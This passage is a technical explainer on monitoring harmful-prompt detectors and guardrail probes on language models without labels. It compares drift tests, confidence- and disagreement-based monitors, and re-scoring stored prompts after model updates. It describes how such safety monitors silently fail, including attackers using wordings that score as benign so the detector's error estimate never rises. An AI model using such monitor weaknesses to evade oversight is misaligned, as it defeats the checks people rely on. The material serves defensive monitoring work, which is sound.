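| More harmful cases | 2.25% | 81% | 1% | 2.8% | 65% |
| More false positives | 1% | 81% | 2% | 2.8% | 29% |
| Both error rates worse | 1% | 41% | 1.4% | 1.8% | 23% |

A rise to 2.8% could mean that the detector is catching a wave of attacks or that it is flagging twice as many benign cases. In the last row, the flag rate is unchanged, although the detector now misses 590 harmful cases instead of 190.

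Outside knowledge of prevalence can narrow the possible error rates. If the operator is sure that prevalence is still at most 1%, at most 1,000 of the 2,800 flags can be correct. At least 1,800 of the 99,000 benign cases must be false positives, which puts the false-positive rate between 1.8% and 2.8%. So when harmful cases are known to be rare, a jump in the flag rate is good evidence of more false positives. It gives almost no information about recall, because any recall from 0% to 100% is consistent with the same flag rate.

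### Why no method works for every kind of drift

The operator also has the score of every case, and it is natural to hope that the full distribution of scores would settle the matter. It doesn't. Suppose benign scores follow a normal curve with mean 0 and harmful scores one with mean 3.2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.326 then gives the starting error rates above. Later, the unlabelled scores look exactly like a mixture of 97.75% from the benign curve and 2.25% from the harmful one. At least three explanations fit this mixture equally well at every score:

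| Explanation | Prevalence | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift: more harmful cases of the usual kind | 2.25% | 81% | 1.0% | 65% |
| Covariate shift: more high-scoring cases, each as likely to be harmful as before | 1.7% | 88% | 1.3% | 53% |
| New benign cases that score like harmful ones | 1% | 81% | 2.0% | 29% |

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) shows that a method that estimates accuracy correctly under label shift must be wrong under covariate shift, and vice versa. More generally, it proves that even someone who knows the old labelled distribution and the new unlabelled one perfectly can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if some assumption about the shift determines the probability of each class for every set of features.

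Suppose two accounts of the new data give the same features but differ on whether some kind of case is harmful. A classifier that flags those cases is right under one account and wrong under the other, and the unlabelled data fit both equally well. Estimating accuracy without labels is therefore as hard as finding the best possible classifier, and every method for doing it relies on an assumption about the shift, whether or not its designers state one.

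### Tests on the distribution of scores

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two samples of scores. For each possible score, it computes the share of each sample at or below that score, then finds the largest difference between the two shares. An operator who treats a significant result as an alarm assumes that the distribution of scores changes if and only if the error rates change.

Earlier examples violate this assumption in both directions. When low benign scores fell by a further point, most scores changed but no verdicts did. When a new policy reclassified 1,000 requests, recall fell by almost half even though the scores stayed the same.

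The test is also poorly suited to low false-positive rates. With n cases in each sample, a difference is significant at the 5% level only if it exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n), which is six percentage points for samples of 1,000. If only the upper tail changes, and the share of cases above the threshold rises from 1% to 2%, the largest difference is one percentage point. Detecting it would take about 37,000 cases in each sample, whereas comparing the two shares directly would take about 1,100. But with a million cases in each sample, a difference of 0.2 percentage points anywhere in the distribution is significant, and most such differences are harmless.

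### Correcting for a change in prevalence

If only prevalence has changed, the flag-rate equation has one unknown left, and the operator can solve it:

prevalence = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

With a flag rate of 2.8% and the original error rates, this gives 0.018/0.80, or 2.25%. Garg and colleagues credit established techniques for estimating the new class proportions to several groups, including Saerens and colleagues (2002) and Lipton and colleagues (2018). The operator can then reweight the old labelled cases to match the new class proportions and calculate precision or total error from them. The operator can also use Bayes' rule to update the probability that a single case is harmful, for example from 50% at 1% prevalence to about 69% at 2.25%.

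The correction assumes that the false-positive rate and recall are fixed, so it cannot detect a change in either. If the false-positive rate has doubled and prevalence is still 1%, the formula again gives a prevalence of about 2.2%, and the operator will think precision has risen to 65% when it has fallen to 29%.

Small errors in the original rates also affect the prevalence estimate. If the flag rate is 1.8% and the false-positive rate was actually 1.4% from the first day, prevalence is 0.5%, not the 1% the formula gives. An error of that size is quite possible for a threshold set on 500 benign cases.

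Covariate shift has a similar correction. The operator weights each old labelled case by how much more common its features have become. This fails for new kinds of case, because there are no old cases with those features to weight.

### Reading errors off the detector's confidence

Many classifiers give a probability along with a verdict. If the probabilities are accurate, a flagged case with an 80% chance of being harmful has a 20% chance of being a false positive. Averaging these false-positive chances over all flagged cases gives the expected share of flags that are false positives. This method needs no labels, but the probabilities have to stay accurate on the new data.

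Score drift alone can make this estimate wrong. In the running example, with harmful scores centred on 2, raising every score by 0.5 cuts precision from 27% to 14%. But the detector still converts scores to probabilities with the old formula, so the higher scores give higher probabilities. Averaging those probabilities puts precision at about 28%, slightly above the original 27%. Garg and colleagues point out that deep networks calibrated on one kind of data are seldom calibrated on another.

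Their own method, average thresholded confidence, avoids using the probabilities at face value. It has two steps:

1. On labelled cases, find the confidence level below which the share of cases equals the classifier's error rate. If the error rate is 10%, and 10% of cases have a confidence below 0.7, the level is 0.7.
2. On new cases, take the share below that level as the estimated error rate. If 16% of them are below 0.7, the estimate is 16%.

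The method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods in tests on images and text, which covered artificial corruptions, newly collected versions of old datasets and unfamiliar subgroups. The method assumes that the share of new examples below the confidence level found on old data still matches the error rate. If attackers discover a wording that scores like an ordinary message, the detector will classify their messages as benign with high confidence, and the estimate will not rise however many get through. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like any other, must fail on some shifts.

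### Predicting errors with a second model

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) adapts Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, which tracks the error rate of labelled cases and limits the total chance of a false alarm. The paper replaces the labels with a second model that predicts, from a case's features, how large the first model's error is likely to be. These predictions are usually poor, but the second model only has to tell cases with large errors from the rest, which is easier if the first model fails mainly on certain recognisable groups.

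The operator uses labelled data to choose one cut-off for the true error and another for the predicted error. A case counts as "high-error" if its true error is above the first cut-off, and the second model picks every case whose predicted error is above the other. The operator chooses the cut-offs to find as many high-error cases as possible while keeping the share of wrong picks below a limit (20% in the experiments).

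Suppose that the second model picks 10% of the labelled cases. Cases that really have high errors make up 8% of all labelled cases, and wrong picks make up the other 2%. After deployment, the model picks 16% of cases. If wrong picks still make up at most 2% of all cases, then at least 14% have high errors, up from the 8% that the model found before. The operator raises an alarm when the rise is larger than chance and the chosen tolerance allow. The false-alarm guarantee depends on wrong picks not becoming more common.

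This condition held in only about half of the researchers' tests. In the other half, the share of wrong picks usually rose less than one percentage point above its old value, which the researchers consider too small to matter much.

They compared their method with a simpler one that treats the predicted errors as true and averages them. One set of experiments used four tabular datasets, on house prices, bicycle hire, credit and health. The researchers removed most examples of a group from the training data, then gradually brought the group back after deployment. The other set used US census data. For each state, they trained a model on 2014 data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied it to other states and to later years.

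| Experiment | Harmful shifts detected | Alarms that were false | Detected by averaging | False alarms when averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups removed and brought back | 83% | 11% | 67% | 41% |
| Census data from other states and years | 48% | 2% | 1% | 19% |

The 83% is less impressive than it looks, because that experiment counted a shift as harmful only if the same method would have detected it using true labels. The census experiment counted a shift as harmful if it raised the model's actual error rate at all. The method missed about half of those shifts, although some of the missed rises may have been too small to matter. When it did raise an alarm, it did so quickly, on average at case 3,727 for a shift that began at case 3,300.

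The second model can only recognise difficulties that appear in its own training data. In another experiment, the first model often made mistakes on photographs of men with blond hair. The second model's training data included labelled photographs of such men, so when they became more common, its estimate of the error rate closely followed the true rate. It would not recognise an entirely new group, or an attack that looks like an ordinary message. It would also raise a false alarm if there were many cases that look difficult but that the first model gets right.

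### Disagreement between models

Many classifiers fit the same training data about equally well but give different answers elsewhere. If they begin to disagree on new cases, the training data no longer settle the right answer, and the deployed classifier may be guessing. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, turn this into a monitor called D3M:

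1. Train a neural network whose last layer gives a range of plausible outputs for each case. The average output provides the deployed classifier's verdict, and random draws from the range act as alternative classifiers.
2. Take many random samples of familiar cases. For each sample, find the alternative that disagrees most often with the deployed classifier and record how often it does so.
3. After deployment, make the same calculation for a batch of new cases. Raise an alarm if the result is higher than 90% of the recorded values.

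The last step gives a false-alarm rate of about 10%. An older method, Detectron, trains a new classifier for each batch to disagree with the deployed one, which takes much more computation and requires the operator to keep the training data. The researchers compared the two methods on three datasets where the deployed classifier was known to do worse: heart patients from different hospitals, a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 photographs, and tissue slides from different hospitals. The table shows how often each method detected the problem.

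| Data | Method | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | D3M | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| Heart disease | Detectron | 24% | 57% | 82% |
| Photographs | D3M | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Photographs | Detectron | 37% | 54% | 83% |
| Tissue slides | D3M | 89% | 93% | 99% |
| Tissue slides | Detectron | 97% | 100% | 96% |

With only 50 photographs, five of the six other methods detected the change at most 12% of the time, close to the false alarm rate. But D3M's results varied a lot, and with 20 heart patients their standard deviation over ten runs was 28 points, more than the average. With 50 heart patients, one general test for a change in the data detected the change 98% of the time, more often than either disagreement method.

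Nguyen and colleagues also used hospital records to predict which patients would die within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little accuracy in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test data, accuracy clearly fell and every method raised alarms.

The theory behind the method assumes that the correct class for given features has not changed. If a company forbids a request that it used to allow, every alternative classifier still wrongly classifies it as benign. The researchers also describe a case in which the alternatives disagree with a poorly trained classifier at least as much on the old data as on the new. The method then detects the change about as rarely as it raises false alarms, however many cases the operator collects.

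Disagreement can also occur without any errors. Assuming the correct classes have not changed, the researchers prove that whenever error rises, some classifier that fits the old data disagrees with the original classifier more often on the new data. Their proof of the converse requires disagreement to rise by at least twice the total variation distance between the old and new data. But the probability of any event, including disagreement between two classifiers, can rise by at most that distance, so the condition cannot hold once the data have changed. The proof therefore does not rule out false alarms on harmless drift.

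Amoukou and colleagues give an example of how false alarms arise. A perfect classifier is still right on cases from a region where it had no training data. Other classifiers that fit the training data just as well can give different answers there, so a monitor based on disagreement raises an alarm. When they ran Detectron on health data, it detected 96% to 98% of harmful shifts in batches of 2,000 cases or more, but 60% of its alarms were false. Their own method detected 40% to 74%, and 2% to 4% of its alarms were false. They did not test D3M, which might do better.

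### Frozen probes after a model update

All these methods try to infer errors on live traffic, where both the cases and the scores may have changed. When a developer replaces the language model that a probe reads, the operator can do a narrower check by scoring old prompts again and seeing whether the verdicts are still right. This works because only the prompts' scores have changed, not their classes.

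Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how much such updates matter. They trained linear probes to separate harmful prompts from benign ones, using a model's activations averaged over each prompt. They set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, then replaced the model with its successor while keeping the probe and threshold unchanged. They made 18 comparisons across 16 updates to public models of up to 9 billion parameters. To reduce the effect of a lucky threshold, they averaged results over 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts. In each split, they used one part to set the threshold and the other to measure the false-positive rate.

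The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one. The table shows some of the comparisons.

| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | Recall before and after | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat model | 17.4 | 40%, 79% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat model | 6.8 | 41%, 68% | 0.920, 0.921 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base model to first stage of chat training | 5.9 | 71%, 90% | 0.973, 0.976 |
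| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, base models | 3.2 | 42%, 57% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to chat model | 1.6 | 37%, 43% | 0.909, 0.913 |
| OLMo 2 7B, last stage of chat training | 1.1 | 83%, 84% | 0.986, 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B chat model, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.06 | 74%, 37% | 0.978, 0.973 |

In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The factor of 17.4 is an average over the random divisions, so it differs from the ratio of those two rates. AUROC fell by only 0.0058, the largest change in any comparison. All 18 comparisons would have passed a published set of AUROC-based criteria for deciding whether a probe is out of date.

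Recall rose in all ten comparisons where the false-positive rate doubled, so those probes were flagging too many prompts. The new version of the Mistral chat model caused the opposite problem. The probe flagged almost no benign prompts, but it caught only half as many harmful ones.

The size of these changes depends on the test setup. The first nine comparisons mostly replaced a base model with a chat model, which received the raw prompt without its usual chat markers. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of them. The other nine mostly compared one chat model with another in the usual chat format, and the rate changed by a factor of two or more, in either direction, in only three. Shire and Kim say they cannot separate the effect of the update from that of the format. When they took the activations from a single position at the end of the formatted prompt, the rate doubled in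 none of the second nine, but two comparisons showed a large fall that they had not shown before. With a looser 5% threshold, the rate changed by a factor of two or more in six of the 18 comparisons, compared with 11 at 1%.

Safety training may raise a probe's false-positive rate more than other updates do. The researchers briefly fine-tuned Mitral 7B on ordinary instructions and, separately, on safety data. In the worst layer, the false-positive rate reached 1.6 times its target after the ordinary training and 21 times after the safety training. They suggest that safety training moves benign prompts towards the side that the probe treats as harmful. Each version came from a single training run, so the exact ratio may not be reliable.

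### The two-moment model

Why does the false-positive rate change so much when AUROC doesn't? Shire and Kim tested whether the mean and the standard deviation of the benign scores are enough to explain it. Write μ₀ and σ₀ for these two numbers before the update and μ₁ and σ₁ for the same numbers afterwards. The model moves and stretches each old benign score:

new score = μ₁ + (old score − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

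It then counts how many of the resulting scores reach the old threshold. In the running example, if the benign mean rises from 0 to 0.5 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.2, the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 6.4%, much more than either change would cause alone.

Before they had any test scores for the second nine updates, the researchers recorded their predictions about the model's fit. They compared the modelled and real changes in seven layers of each update, which gave 63 combinations. The modelled change was within a factor of 1.5 of the real one in 90.5% of them, compared with 73% for a simpler version that used only the change in the mean. Many of these combinations had hardly changed, which makes them easy to model. Among the 22 that changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the model was close in 17 and the simpler version in nine. The model needs the scores from after the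 update, so it can explain a change but cannot forecast it.

### Re-scoring stored benign prompts

An operator can use the same two numbers to check a new model. The threshold came from a set of benign prompts, and if the operator has kept them, the new model can process them again. The check calculates

estimated change = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)]

where T is the threshold, and raises an alarm if the result is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the example above, the estimated change is 6.4.

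Shire and Kim tried this and four other checks on 156 combinations of update, data and layer from the first nine comparisons. They called a combination damaged if the false-positive rate on other benign prompts had at least doubled or halved.

| Check | Damaged combinations caught | Undamaged combinations cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria based on AUROC | 1.9% | 100% |
| Average thresholded confidence | 47.9% | more than 89.8% |
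| Estimated change from mean and standard deviation | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Counting stored prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |

Counting the stored prompts that now reach the threshold works about as well as the formula. Both methods make errors, partly because only about ten of 1,000 stored prompts start above a 1% threshold. If the true rate rises to exactly 2%, the count will be about 20, give or take four or five, so the check can easily get a borderline case wrong.

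The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test caught slightly more damage but raised an alarm on almost half of the undamaged combinations. These false alarms would matter more in ordinary use than in this experiment, where about two-thirds of the combinations were damaged. If only one update in five did damage, about 69% of the alarms from the estimated change would be genuine, compared with 35% of those from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

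Average thresholded confidence ranked the damaged combinations above the undamaged ones slightly more reliably than the estimated change did, with an AUROC of 0.965 against 0.952. It still missed half of the damage because an alarm limit of 2 or 0.5 suited its scores poorly. A monitor can therefore rank well but have a badly placed threshold, just like the detectors it checks.

### Re-setting the threshold

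If the false-positive rate has changed, the operator can correct it by resetting the threshold, without changing the probe. The new threshold is the score that 1% of the same stored prompts reach on the updated model. In the example with a new mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.2, the threshold rises from 2.326 to 3.29.

In the first nine comparisons, re-setting the threshold on 1,000 stored prompts brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. These are averages, so an operator who wants 95% confidence that the rate stays within the limit should apply the order-statistic method to the new scores.

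Re-setting the threshold does not always restore recall. When the Mistral base model was replaced by its chat successor, recall rose from 40% to 79% with the old threshold, then fell to 35% after the re-set. In most of the other comparisons, recall after the re-set was close to its original value or higher. Where it is lower, the update has made the two classes harder for the probe to separate at that false-positive rate, and the operator may need to train a new probe.

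The new threshold can also be set from live traffic instead of stored prompts, by keeping the flag rate the same. Shire and Kim found that this works if prevalence stays the same, but when they raised the harmful share of the traffic from 1% to 5%, recall fell to between 20% and 32%. A fixed flag rate makes the detector more permissive as attacks become more common. By the flag-rate equation, if 5% of cases are harmful and the detector may flag only 1.8% of all cases, it can catch at most 36% of the harmful ones, even with no false positives.

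### What stored cases leave out

This check still depends on labels, because someone established earlier that the stored prompts were benign. Reusing those labels is reasonable after a model update, but not after a policy change, because some of the stored prompts may now count as harmful.

Scoring benign prompts also doesn't directly measure misses. After the update to the Mistral chat model, it would have shown that the probe was flagging far too few prompts, but only harmful prompts could show that recall had halved. An operator who has kept labelled harmful prompts can score those again too, but the result applies only to old kinds of attack.

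Stored prompts also miss new kinds of benign traffic. If a service adds a feature, its stored prompts contain no examples of people using that feature, so the false-positive rate measured on them may stay at 1% while users of the feature see many false flags. An anonymous study cited by Shire and Kim found that resetting a threshold on prompts from a different population leaves the false-positive rate off target.

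Stored cases can still help the operator work out why the flag rate changed. When it rises from 1.8% to 2.8%, for example, the operator can score the stored prompts again. If 2% of them now reach the threshold, up from 1%, the scores have drifted, and resetting the threshold will help. If the share is still 1%, the traffic has changed. The operator then has to label some recent flags to see whether they are attacks or a new kind of benign case, and some unflagged cases to look for misses.

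| Signal | What it reveals | What it assumes | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | A change in the total number of flags | Prevalence and recall are known or stable | A fall in recall offset by more false positives |
| Score-distribution test | A change anywhere in the scores | Scores change when errors do, and only then | New policies; small changes in the tail |
| Label-shift correction | The new prevalence and precision | Both error rates are unchanged | Any change in those error rates |
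| Average confidence | More cases that the detector finds doubtful | Confidence is still as reliable as before | Confident mistakes, such as disguised attacks |
| Second model that predicts errors | More cases of a kind known to cause errors | Its wrong picks do not become more common | Kinds of error missing from its training data |
| Disagreement between models | Cases that the training data do not settle | The correct class for given features is unchanged | Mistakes that all the models share |
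| Stored benign cases, scored again | A changed false-positive rate after a model update | Old labels still hold and the stored cases resemble current traffic | Misses and new kinds of traffic |
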